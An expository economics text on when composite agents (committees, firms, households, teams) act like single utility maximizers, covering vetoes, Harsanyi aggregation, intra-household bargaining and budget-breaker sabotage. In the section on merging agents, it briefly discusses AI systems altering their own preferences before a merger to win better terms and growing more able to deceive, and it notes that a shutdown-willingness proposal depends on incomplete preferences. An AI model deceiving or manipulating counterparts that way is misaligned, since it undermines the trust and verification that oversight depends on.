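An observer who cannot see the bargaining inside a composite can still see what it chooses. Its choices are coherent if one fixed ranking of outcomes could explain them across menus (the sets of options available on each occasion). The observer can then treat the composite as a single agent and write its ranking as a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes it ranks higher.

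The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the composite picks an option from a menu, it should pick the same option after some of the others disappear. Writing $c(S)$ for the choice from menu $S$, the axiom requires

$$T\subseteq S\ \text{ and }\ c(S)\in T\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c(T)=c(S)$$

A diner violates the axiom by ordering fish when the kitchen has fish, steak and pasta, but steak when the pasta runs out. If the observer can see the choice from every menu of two or three options, the axiom holds exactly when some ranking without ties fits those choices.

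### Fixed outside options

Suppose headquarters can choose among three plans, no further payments are possible, and each division can always refuse and take its outside option.

| Plan | Headquarters | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| No agreement | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Headquarters likes P best, but software would refuse it. The firm therefore picks Q when Q is available, picks R when it is not, and reaches no agreement when only P is on offer. The ranking Q > R > no agreement > P explains all these choices.

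This works for any composite whose components have fixed outside options that the arbiter knows. The composite picks the arbiter's favourite among the options that no component would veto, so its apparent utility function is the arbiter's own with the other options moved to the bottom. An observer of the firm might conclude that P is a poor plan, even though P produces more in total than Q.

### Outside options that depend on the menu

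The ranking breaks down when the menu includes a component's outside option. Suppose a composite consists of an arbiter and a component A, and A can take option $z$ without the arbiter's consent.

| Option | Arbiter | Component A |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 3 | 1 |
| $x$ | 2 | 2 |
| $z$ | 0 | 1.5 |

If the menu contains only $x$ and $y$, A gets nothing by refusing, so the arbiter picks $y$. If $z$ is also available, A vetoes $y$ because it can get 1.5 alone, and the arbiter picks $x$. No single ranking fits both choices, since the first requires $y$ above $x$ and the second requires $x$ above $y$. Similarly, an employee's job offer from a rival can change which project her firm chooses. She stays in either case, but the offer gets her the project she prefers, and someone who does not know about the offer sees the firm switch projects for no apparent reason.

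Treating "$y$ when $z$ is available" and "$y$ when it is not" as different outcomes could restore coherence, but an observer who may redescribe outcomes this way after every surprise can fit a ranking to any behaviour. The example also passes a stricter test, which records the options each component can take alone and applies the axiom only to menus where these options are the same.

Payments between the arbiter and A can also restore coherence. If $y$ were worth 3.2 to the arbiter and such payments were possible, the arbiter would choose $y$ from both menus and pay A 0.5 to accept it when $z$ was available. Like the fully informed broker, the arbiter then chooses the option with the largest total, so a change in outside options affects only the payments.

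Without such payments, an outsider who controls $z$ may be able to exploit the composite with a money pump, a series of trades that each seem worthwhile to an agent but return it to its starting point with less money. Suppose a fixed pay scale stops the firm and the employee from paying each other, but both can pay a headhunter. The employee pays 0.5 for the rival offer, which moves the firm from $y$ to $x$, a change worth 1 to her. The firm then pays 0.5 to have the offer withdrawn, which moves it back to $y$, a change worth 1 to the firm. They are back where they began, and the headhunter has earned 1. The scheme fails if the employee expects the firm to respond, because she then has no reason to buy the offer.

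### Consent measured from the status quo

Components may instead compare each proposal with what they already have. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous agreement. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. If they have a plain cheese pizza, they will accept either topping. Once they have one topping, the member who wanted it vetoes a swap for the other.

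The committee's choice between the two toppings therefore depends on which one it was offered first. The committee isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent agent would switch for a penny. It also can't be money-pumped, because every trade it accepts leaves no member worse off, so no series of trades can bring it back to the same pizza with less money.

Wentworth calls preferences consistent if they contain no cycles, and argues that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options. The committee needs as many members as the preferences' order dimension, which is two in the pizza example. An observer can therefore describe a path-dependent system as a committee, but this does not show that the system contains separate parts with the members' preferences.

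Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Suppose one investor always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in shares, another always keeps one-quarter, and their combined wealth is 100. At the same prices, their combined shareholding is 65 if the first investor owns 80 of that wealth, but 35 if the second does. The distribution of wealth acts as a hidden internal state, so the market as a whole has no utility function over its total holdings. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent.

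Consent by itself places few restrictions on behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, studied an agent that must choose something at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. They excluded indifference between different options because allowing it would have let any behaviour satisfy the condition. They compared twenty versions of the condition, which differed in how complete and consistent the agent's preferences had to be, and found that only two were distinct. The stricter one rules out cycles in which the agent moves from $x$ to $y$, from $y$ to $z$ and from $z$ back to $x$. The weaker one allows these cycles but rules out moving from $x$ to $y$ and back.

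An arbiter that chooses among the acceptable options makes behaviour more predictable. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, developed a model of this kind for individuals who tend to stick with what they have. With no status quo, the agent maximizes a utility function $U$ over the menu. With a status quo $x$, it first discards every option outside a set $Q(x)$ and then maximizes the same function:

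$$c(S,x)=\arg\max_{\omega\,\in\, S\cap Q(x)}U(\omega)$$

Masatlioglu and Ok prove that, for a finite set of options, behaviour fits this model exactly when it satisfies three conditions. The weak axiom must hold among menus with the same status quo. Making an option the status quo must never count against it when there is only one alternative. A status quo that loses to everything else on the menu must not affect the choice. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Jack Knetsch, who offered people a choice between two goods. About half chose the first good when they started with neither, but about 90 percent kept it when they started with it. Masatlioglu and Ok also cite tests of the last condition, which between 75 and 85 percent of subjects satisfied.

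If we read $U$ as the arbiter's payoff and $Q(x)$ as the options that no component would veto, the model describes a composite governed by consent. If every component prefers $x$ to the status quo $z$, and $y$ to $x$, then every component also prefers $y$ to $z$. So a composite that picks $x$ over $y$ when it starts from $z$, but moves to $y$ once it has $x$, cannot consist of an arbiter and vetoing components with fixed payoffs. The general model allows that pattern, but the stronger version that Masatlioglu and Ok also study does not.

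In the stronger version, the agent has several criteria $u_1,\dots,u_k$. It considers only options that are at least as good as the status quo on every criterion, and chooses the one with the largest sum:

$$c(S,x)=\arg\max_{\omega\in S,\ u(\omega)\ge u(x)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i(\omega)$$

For a finite set of options, this is equivalent to the model in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005). The formula fits a benevolent arbiter that maximizes the components' total gain with everyone's consent, but it can also fit a self-interested one. Suppose a self-interested arbiter also needs everyone's consent, refuses any change that lowers its own payoff, and gets a different payoff from each option. We can then treat its payoff as one of the criteria and multiply it by a very large number. The vetoes stay the same, but the sum now ranks options as the arbiter does. An observer sees only choices,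 which do not fix the scale of each criterion, and so cannot tell whether the arbiter is benevolent.

### Contracts that complete the preferences

Wentworth later changed his mind about the pizza committee. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author credit Nate Soares with persuading him that a group with vetoes passes up gains and has reason to become a utility maximizer. In their example, two people, David and John, rank more toppings.

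| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they veto both trades, David gets an average utility of 2 and John gets 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, David gets 2.5 and John gets 2.

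The agreement may need a lottery when one trade is more common than the other. If they start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. They can solve this by letting David keep his veto with probability 2/3. They then end up with anchovy as often as before, but always get pepperoni in place of mushroom, so both gain 0.25 on average.

The argument applies whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. If no such trio exists, a utility function can already describe the group's preferences. A group that keeps signing beneficial contracts should therefore end up with a single utility function, although chance may decide which one. Elliott Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems willing to shut down relies on their preferences remaining incomplete, so this result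 would affect it.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as an intuitive sketch and points out several gaps. David and John must expect the same pattern of offers, or they may not find odds that both accept. They also ignore future trades when they use their vetoes, but think ahead when they sign the contract. The essay suggests that this difference could make sense if a designer or evolution set the preferences in advance. Alternatively, David and John could think ahead throughout. If they knew an offer of pepperoni would follow an offer of anchovy, they could accept both trades as a package without any lasting change in their preferences.

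The contract also requires commitment, because when someone offers David pepperoni for his anchovy, he would rather use the veto he gave up. Private information may also prevent some contracts. *Why Not Subagents?* observes that a third party could earn a share of the gains by arranging such contracts, and asks economists who deny that markets have a representative agent why they are not already rich. But this third party would be a self-interested arbiter. If it did not know how much each side valued the contract, it would leave some worthwhile contracts unsigned, as the profit-seeking broker does. Incomplete preferences could therefore persist even if everyone were trying to profit from completing them.

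### Beliefs that look like tastes

A revenue-maximizing arbiter ranks components by virtual value, which depends on its beliefs about them. In the earlier auction example, A won with a virtual value of 0.6 to B's 0.4, although B valued the good at 1.2 and A at 0.8. Suppose the arbiter now learns that the maximum possible value for B was 1.5, not 2. B's virtual value rises to $2(1.2)-1.5=0.9$, and the arbiter gives the good to B.

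An observer sees the composite switch from serving A to serving B, as if its tastes had changed, even though neither component's value has changed and the arbiter still wants only revenue. Any agent may choose differently when it learns more about its options, but the arbiter has learned nothing new about how much B wants the good, since B had already reported 1.2. It has learned only that it no longer needs to discourage higher types of B from understating their values.

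The composite's choices are coherent if values are independent, virtual values rise with true values, and the arbiter's beliefs and the components' reports stay the same. With the original beliefs, the ranking is A, then B, then leaving the good idle. If A drops out, the good goes to B, whose value exceeds its reserve price of 1. An observer could therefore mistake the composite for a single agent with a modest preference for A. The observer could test this by telling the arbiter both true values. The arbiter would then give the good to B and charge 1.2, whereas an agent that really preferred A would still favour A.

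### Coherence without efficiency

A composite can be coherent without serving its components well. In the firm with three plans, both divisions would prefer R to Q, but headquarters always picks Q because it earns 5 from Q and only 4 from R. No outsider can use this to pump money from headquarters. A money-pump argument shows only that an agent should avoid losses by its own standards, and by those standards headquarters would lose by switching to R. A revenue-seeking arbiter that leaves a resource idle while every component wants it can be just as coherent.

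John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what more is necessary for the composite's utility to reflect its components' welfare. Suppose the composite and all its components maximize expected utility, and the composite is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every component is. The composite's utility then depends only on the components' utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each component's expected utility, and it also averages the composite's, so the dependence must be linear:

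$$W=b+\sum_i w_i u_i$$

If the composite also prefers whatever every component prefers, there is a set of positive weights that fits its preferences.

A self-interested arbiter breaks the indifference condition, because two plans can be equally good for every component and still bring the arbiter different revenue. Even if we count headquarters as another component, no weighted sum explains the firm's choice of Q. Give headquarters a weight of 1, software a weight of $a$ and hardware a weight of $b$. Choosing Q over P requires $a-b\ge 1$, while choosing Q over R requires $a+b\le 1/3$, and no nonnegative weights satisfy both. If headquarters has no weight, the sum favors R over Q, because both divisions prefer R.

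The firm is also passing up a gain. A lottery that selects P with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4 would give headquarters 5.2, software 3.6 and hardware 4.8 on average, all more than they get from Q. But if the lottery selected P, software would want to take its outside option of 3 instead of the 2 it gets from P. The firm can get this gain only if software can give up its veto before the draw.

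### Trusting the merged agent

Ngo raises the same difficulty about merging agents. He wants a scale-free theory of agency, one that applies equally to the parts of a mind, a whole person, a company or a country, and he doubts that Harsanyi's weighted sum can serve this purpose. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and each extra cake is worth as much to them as the last. If they merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give every cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it will not care who gets the cakes, so the smallest incentive could lead it to give them all to one person. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the larger weight, but the loser would then want to break the agreement.

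Critics reply that the example depends on unusual preferences. If each extra cake is worth less to a person than the last, a weighted sum will usually divide the cakes. Even people with Ngo's assumed preferences could find an acceptable rule if they did not know in advance whose cakes would take fewer resources to make. Suppose their resources could make ten cakes for one person or five for the other, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one who could get ten. Splitting the resources equally gives each of them an average of 3.75 cakes, while spending everything on the person who could get ten gives each of them an average of 5.

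Another critic argues that two merging AI systems should reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can gain without the other losing, because otherwise they could agree on a better merger. If lotteries are possible, every point on this frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, so the merged system should be a utility maximizer.

Ngo answers that the parties may have no safe way to build such a system. He compares the merger to a marriage in which one partner becomes a dictator who takes full account of the other's utility. This would be efficient because all their decisions would fit together, but the other partner would have little reason to expect the dictator to stay considerate once in power. The couple are more likely to keep separate responsibilities, even if some of their decisions then conflict. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic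 competition for the same reason.

One proposed solution is for the AIs to jointly supervise the construction of a successor from agreed source code, then hand over their resources to it. Ngo accepts that this could work if the code contained an explicit utility function, but not if it were a neural network that neither side could interpret. An AI might also change its own preferences before the merger to get better terms, for example by making itself angry whenever it did not receive cake. Critics suggest that each side could infer the other's real preferences from its history, or that AIs might learn to reveal their internal workings verifiably. Ngo expects the ability to deceive to improve along with the ability to detect deception.

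Given these replies, Ngo's argument depends on how well the parties can verify and enforce an agreement. If they can do both, they can adopt a weighted sum of their utilities, which leaves no gains unrealized. Otherwise, an arbiter that is benevolent now may later become self-interested, so components have reason to keep their vetoes even though the vetoes block worthwhile changes.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which Ngo co-wrote, examines when every component would want to join a merger. In one version of the model, a component's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Adding these utilities with fixed weights and turning the sum back into probabilities gives logarithmic pooling, so the composite is a case of Harsanyi's weighted sum. All the components can gain from such a pool when there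 are three or more outcomes, but with only two outcomes, one of two components can gain only if the other loses. Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities and amounts to letting a randomly chosen component decide, can never benefit some components without hurting others.

For example, suppose two components assign probabilities of (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) and (0.98, 0.005, 0.015) to three outcomes. An equally weighted logarithmic pool raises the probability of their shared favourite to about 0.983 and gives the other two outcomes about 0.009 each. Each component's expected utility rises from about −0.109 to −0.102. The gain is small and depends on the components agreeing almost completely about what they want.

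### The head of the family

Households are a good test of these ideas because surveys record what they buy when prices and incomes change. Gary Becker's 1974 "rotten kid theorem" gives a reason to expect coherent behaviour even from selfish family members. As Bergstrom (2005) explains in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, it concerns a family whose caring head gives money to everyone else. Each member, however selfish, then does best by maximizing the family's total income.

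Suppose a parent always divides the family's income of 100 equally with a child. The child could raise their own income by 1 through an act that lowers the parent's by 3. The total would fall to 98, and the parent would adjust the gift so that each had 49 instead of 50. The child therefore has no reason to do it. The equal division discourages the act without the parent having to announce a punishment.

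Bergstrom's earlier paper, *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), shows with examples that the theorem can fail if utility is not transferable. Roughly, utility is transferable when money can shift welfare from one member to another at a rate that does not depend on their actions. Bergstrom gives a necessary and sufficient condition on utility functions for the kind of transferability the theorem requires.

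The theorem can fail when the child values leisure. Suppose the child has 60 hours a week to divide between leisure and work at \$10 an hour, and the parent earns \$400. The child's welfare is consumption multiplied by hours of leisure, and the parent again divides all income equally. The child then does best by working only 10 hours. The family has \$500, so each gets \$250 and the child's welfare is 12,500. If the child worked 20 hours and received \$320 of the resulting \$600, the child's welfare would rise to 12,800 and the parent would have \$280. But once the child had done the work, the parent would divide the \$600 equally, leaving the child's welfare at only 12,000, so the child does not do the extra work.

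The parent in this example is a benevolent arbiter who cannot commit in advance. Dijkstra (2002) explains in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* that the order of moves matters. According to Becker's rotten kid theorem, an altruist gets the best outcome only by moving after the selfish members, so that her gifts can respond to what they do. The Samaritan's dilemma implies that she gets it only by moving first, because if she waits, the others may save or work too little in expectation of her help. Lundberg and Pollak (2003) add that Becker's result can fail badly when a family faces an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to move house or have a child.

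### What couples buy

If Becker's result holds and the head gives money to every member, the household's purchases should depend on its total income, not on who earns it. Economists call this income pooling. If a dollar moves from the husband's pay to the wife's, only the size of the head's gifts changes.

A household that maximizes one utility function should also satisfy Slutsky symmetry. Let $q_i$ be the quantity of good $i$ it buys, $p_j$ the price of good $j$, and $Y$ its total spending. When a price rises, suppose someone gives the household just enough money to afford what it bought before. The remaining effect of the price of $j$ on purchases of $i$ is

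$$S_{ij}=\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_j}+q_j\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial Y}$$

For a single utility maximizer, $S_{ij}=S_{ji}$. If, after compensation, a one-dollar rise in the price of coffee increases purchases of tea by two units, then a one-dollar rise in the price of tea must also increase purchases of coffee by two units.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what should happen if two people with different preferences share a household. They assumed only that the outcome is efficient, so neither partner could gain without the other losing. The household then acts as if it maximized $\mu u_A+(1-\mu)u_B$, where the weight $\mu$ may depend on prices, incomes and anything else that affects the partners' bargaining power. A price change has its ordinary effect on demand and also a second effect, through $\mu$:

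$$S_{ij}=\Sigma_{ij}+\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial\mu}\left(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial p_j}+q_j\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial Y}\right)$$

The first part, $\Sigma$, is symmetric. The second is the product of a term that depends only on $i$ and a term that depends only on $j$, so it forms a matrix of rank one. A couple can therefore violate symmetry, but only through this rank-one matrix. With four goods or fewer, any violation could be written this way, so the test needs at least five goods.

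Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. The data rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. The data also rejected income pooling for couples, but did not reject any of the restrictions that follow from efficiency. Browning, Chiappori, François Bourguignon and Valérie Lechene had reported a similar pattern in French data in 1993.

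A faulty survey or a poor statistical model of demand could produce violations of symmetry in any household, so finding them among couples but not single people suggests that they come from combining two people's preferences. The support for efficiency is weaker, because the test may have failed to reject it only because the data were not precise enough. The test could in principle detect some kinds of inefficiency, since the second matrix can have rank two if partners decide separately how much to spend on shared goods and both contribute to all of them.

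The result does not show whether a couple has a benevolent arbiter. Suppose one partner makes every decision to suit himself, but must leave the other at least as well off as her outside option would. If he knows her preferences, he will choose an efficient outcome, and under standard assumptions we can describe him as maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. Her weight rises when her outside option improves. This case is the continuous version of the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, and this couple passes the same test as one that bargains as equals.

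Other evidence comes from distribution factors, variables that affect bargaining power but not preferences or the household's total budget. Examples are each partner's share of a given income and the terms of divorce law. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, analyse what economists can test and identify with them. In an efficient household, every distribution factor acts only through $\mu$, so different factors must affect the goods in the same proportions. Suppose a rise in the wife's share of income increases spending on children's clothes by \$30 and reduces spending on tobacco by \$15. If a change in divorce law increases clothes spending by \$10, it should reduce tobacco spending by \$5.

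Efficiency fails more clearly in some farm households. Christopher Udry found that families in Burkina Faso used inputs less intensively on women's plots than on comparable men's plots. The families could have grown more by moving some inputs to the women's plots. Based on Ngo's dictator argument, one possible reason is that a husband who gives up fertilizer may not trust his wife to share the larger harvest, or she may not trust him to let her keep it.

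Maurizio Mazzocco tested commitment more directly in 2007, using American data on household spending over time. If partners could bind themselves to a plan when they married, later changes in their bargaining power would not change how much weight the plan gave each partner's preferences. If they could not, a partner whose outside option improved could demand better terms, and the household's spending would shift in that partner's favour. Mazzocco rejected full commitment. A couple can therefore look efficient in a single year's purchases and still miss out on longer-term gains, such as those from one partner giving up a career in return for promises that the other may not keep.

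## Monitors, residual claimants and budget breakers in the theory of the firm

Partners who cannot rely on each other's promises may ask someone else to enforce them, but the enforcer also needs a reason to do the job. Some economists who study why firms exist have proposed giving the enforcer a financial stake in what the team produces. An arbiter's self-interest caused losses in the auction and trading models, but here it is supposed to prevent losses from moral hazard, the temptation to do less than one should when others share the resulting loss and cannot see the shirking.

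### The monitor who keeps what is left

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz observed in 1972 that when people work as a team, the total output does not show how much each of them contributed, so a member can shirk unnoticed.

Suppose a team has two members, its output is $e_1+e_2$, and an effort of $e$ costs the member who makes it $e^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1 each, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1 and leaves a net gain of 1. If the members split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each stops at an effort of 0.5. Output is then 1, the total cost of effort is 0.25, and the net gain is 0.75. The loss from equal sharing grows quickly with the size of the team. With ten members, the net gain is 0.95, compared with 5 at the efficient effort.

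*階層組織の失敗* (鵜野 2024), a Japanese review of the debate about team incentives, illustrates the problem with a bonus plan that the chemical company Du Pont announced for its fibres division in 1988. A marketing specialist there planned to cut her advertising budget by 10 to 20 percent. If that saved \$10,000 and half went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, her bonus would rise by 25 cents.

Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to have a specialist watch the members and adjust their pay or dismiss them. The monitor might shirk too, so they made her the residual claimant, the party that keeps what is left after everyone else has been paid. In the two-member team, a monitor could pay each member a wage of 0.5 for an effort of 1 and keep the remaining 1. If she failed to notice that one member was making only half the effort, she would lose 0.5 of her own money. They also gave the monitor the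 rights to hire and dismiss members, to be the common party to all their contracts, and to sell the whole position. In their view, owning a firm means holding this bundle of rights.

Monitoring does better than equal sharing only if it costs less than the loss from shirking that it prevents. That loss is 0.25 in the two-member team and 4.05 in the ten-member team.

### Why no division of the output works

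Holmstrom (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no way of dividing a team's output can make monitoring unnecessary if pay depends only on total output and the members always divide all of it.

Let $x^*$ be the efficient output and $s_i(x)$ the pay of member $i$ when output is $x$. At the efficient level, a little more effort costs a member exactly what it adds to output. A member who reduces output by a small amount $\varepsilon$ therefore saves about $\varepsilon$ in effort, and will do so unless their pay falls by at least as much:

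$$s_i(x^*)-s_i(x^*-\varepsilon)\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon$$

Because no one can tell from output who shirked, this must hold for all $n$ members, so their total pay must fall by about $n\varepsilon$. But if they always divide the whole output, their total pay falls by only $\varepsilon$, so the condition cannot hold for a team of two or more. In the two-member example, each saves $\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2/2$, so total pay would have to fall by $2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$, which is more than $\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

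Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full version of this proof. He points out that a shorter calculus argument would cover only pay rules that change smoothly with output, whereas this proof also covers rules with sudden jumps.

The theorem depends on output being the only available measure. Suppose the team also has a customer rating equal to the first member's effort plus half the second's. Twice the rating minus the output then equals the first member's effort. If the first member receives this amount and the second receives the rest of the output, each is paid for their own effort, and both choose an effort of 1 without any outsider. A monitor can therefore help by supplying any measure that weighs the members' efforts differently from output.

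### The budget breaker

Without such a measure, the team can still get efficient effort if it gives up its output whenever that output falls short of a target. Suppose each member receives 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. A member who expects the other to make an effort of 1 can do the same and keep 0.5, or fall short and receive nothing. Both therefore work, and the team's net gain is 1.

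If the team falls short and produces only 1.9, its members would rather divide that output than throw it away, and if they expect to do that, they are back to sharing the output. Holmstrom proposed a budget breaker, a third party that absorbs the difference between what the team produces and what its members are paid. An outsider with a claim to the 1.9 will not agree to cancel the contract. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms that partly separate ownership from labour over partnerships that divide everything among their workers. The data-centre scheme of Clarke and Groves similarly gets honest reports only by letting payments differ from the cost of the project.

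A budget breaker does much less than a monitor. It does not watch anyone or contribute to production, and it receives nothing when the scheme works. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, describes such a manager as an agent of the agents, and so truly a "public servant".

But the all-or-nothing bonus has other equilibria. If each member expects the other to do nothing, neither will work, because reaching the target alone would cost 2 and pay only 1. *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (Holmstrom 1999) discusses a smoother rule that avoids this by deducting the whole shortfall from every member's pay. If output is 1.5, each member's pay falls from 1 to 0.5 and the budget breaker keeps the remaining 0.5. Each member then bears the full cost of their own shirking, whatever the other does. But members must be able to pay, since each would owe 1 if nobody worked.

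### How the budget breaker profits from failure

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that the budget breaker now has the incentive to cheat. It receives nothing when the two-member team reaches its target, so it can do better by secretly paying one member just over 0.5 to make no effort, which leaves that member slightly better off than working. Output is then 1, and the budget breaker keeps nearly 0.5 of it after the bribe. The other member has worked unpaid and ends with −0.5. The total net gain is 0.5, less than the team would have had by sharing equally.

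A smaller act of sabotage is even more profitable. The budget breaker can pay a member just over 1 to miss the target slightly. It then keeps nearly 2 and has nearly 1 left after the bribe, which is the bonus that the honest member has lost. Almost no output is wasted this time, but a member who expects to be cheated this way will not work at all.

Giving the budget breaker a share of success does not solve the problem. If each member receives 0.8 for reaching the target and the budget breaker receives 0.4, the budget breaker can still arrange with one member to miss the target narrowly, compensate that member for the lost 0.8 and keep nearly 1.2 instead of 0.4. Its gain is always about equal to the honest member's bonus, which must exceed 0.5 to make the work worthwhile.

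The smoother rule is also vulnerable. For the honest member to work, their pay must fall by about $\varepsilon$ whenever output falls by about $\varepsilon$. The budget breaker and its accomplice receive everything else, so their combined income hardly changes, while the accomplice saves effort worth about $\varepsilon$, which the two can share. Therefore, no rule based on output alone can produce efficient effort if one party collects the whole residual and can secretly pay members.

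Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as a reason why firms rely on supervision so much more than on budget breaking, although supervision costs more.

### Can the team control its budget breaker?

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, accepted that an outsider might cheat but argued that the right payment scheme could remove the incentive. According to 鵜野, Gaynor proposed several protections. If members can see the output, a missed target proves that somebody cheated, so they can dismiss the outsider and send the forfeited output to charity. Rival outsiders could compete for the position by offering to take less. Or the team could pay the outsider a fixed fee, so that the outsider would gain nothing from failure even if nobody else could see the output. In the example, each member might receive 0.9 for reaching the target and the outsider 0.2 whatever happened.

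Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller defended Eswaran and Kotwal in 1992, arguing that members who can dismiss the outsider can also force the outsider to return the forfeited output, which would make the penalty an empty threat. The scheme needs an outsider who is independent of the team, and Gaynor had conceded that workers in a bureaucracy can hardly threaten to dismiss their boss.

Hammond and Miller also doubted that members could detect cheating. In a real firm, output may fall short because a machine breaks down, so a missed target does not prove sabotage. Members may not know whether they missed the target. At Du Pont, a union representative asked how workers could check whether the division had reached its profit target, since managers had many ways to adjust the accounts.

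An outsider paid a fixed fee has no stake in the result, and so has little reason to set the right target or measure the output carefully. Someone also still has to receive the forfeited output. If a charity receives it, the charity gains by bribing a member to shirk. If the outsider is supposed to pass the money on, he may keep it. A second outsider brought in to check the first would also have something to gain, and would need to be checked too.

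Hammond and Miller also did not think that concern for reputation would keep the outside director honest. In the last year before retirement, a director has no future job to protect and can take bribes freely. Members who foresee this will dismiss the director a year earlier, which makes that year the last one, and the same reasoning then applies to the year before. But this argument requires everyone to know when the relationship will end, because a director who might always be needed next year still has a future job to protect.

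In *More on moral hazard in organizations*, Gaynor (1992) replied that these objections concerned the relevance of his scheme to real organizations and had not refuted the theory. He also noted that the debate might not matter, because firms rarely use penalties and bonuses of Holmstrom's type. Pay that rises steadily with results is far more common, and he called for more research on what firms do.

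Gaynor's scheme works if output has no random component and the forfeited output goes to someone who cannot bribe the members. Hammond and Miller gave good reasons to doubt that many firms meet those conditions, but neither they nor Gaynor had data on how often budget breakers sabotage their teams.

### When effective incentives cost too much

An arbiter may also choose poor incentives without sabotaging anyone. In *The principal's moral hazard*, Miller and Whitford (2007) consider a principal (the party others work for) who could use bonuses to obtain efficient effort. They show that bonuses large enough to work may cost the principal more than it gains from the extra effort.

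For example, suppose a project is worth 100 to an employer if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.5 if the employee makes no special effort and 0.9 if she does, and the effort costs her 20. The effort is worthwhile overall because it adds 40 on average, which is more than it costs. To make it worthwhile for her, the employer must offer a bonus of 50 for success, since the effort raises her chance of receiving it by 0.4. But she will then receive the bonus nine times in ten, at an average cost of 45, which leaves the employer with 45. It would have 50 if it offered no bonus and accepted the lower chance of success.

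Suppose the employer can instead spend 15 on watching the employee and pay her 20 for her effort. It then keeps 55, so it chooses to monitor her.

| Employer's choice | Employer keeps | Employee keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Bonus of 50 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Monitoring | 55 | 0 | 55 |

The bonus would produce the largest total, but it leaves 25 with the employee. The employer rejects it for a reason like that of a seller who turns away low-value buyers to avoid leaving gains with the others. If the employee could pay 25 for the job in advance, the employer would choose the bonus and keep 70. Miller and Whitford note that public agencies cannot use solutions based on penalties or joint ownership, which may explain why they rely so heavily on supervision. In this account, monitoring can result as easily from the employer's self-interest as from employees' untrustworthiness,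 which is the usual explanation.

### Teams that punish themselves

Rasmusen showed that a team may not need an outsider if its members dislike risk. Holmstrom's theorem assumes that members care only about their expected pay, so the only way to make all of them worse off after a failure is to take money out of the team. A lottery over how the money is divided can make risk-averse members worse off while keeping all of it in the team.

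In Rasmusen's "scapegoat" contract, when output falls short, one team member chosen at random pays a fine, and the others share the output and the fine. In his "massacre" contract, every member except one chosen at random pays a fine, and that one takes all the output and the fines. Both contracts divide the whole output among the team. If either works, everyone makes the efficient effort and no one is fined.

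The two contracts are the same for a team of two. Suppose each member feels a loss of money twice as strongly as a gain. If the team misses its target, a coin toss decides which member pays 0.25 and which receives the output plus 0.25. For a member who expects the other to make an effort of 1, the most tempting deviation is to cut their own effort to 1/2. Output would then be 1.5, so the member would either lose 0.25, which feels like losing 0.5, or gain 1.75. The average is 0.625, or 0.5 after subtracting the effort cost of 0.125, which is no better than working. Any larger fine makes shirking strictly worse than working.

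With more than two members, the massacre requires much smaller fines. Under the same assumptions, the smallest fines that prevent shirking are as follows:

| Team size | Scapegoat | Massacre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 0.45 |

Each member normally earns 1, so a ten-member team would need a scapegoat who could pay more than four times that. The average payment to each member is the same under both contracts, but the massacre puts the most probability on the worst result. Rasmusen proves that if any contract that divides the whole output can induce efficient effort from a team of identical members, the massacre can.

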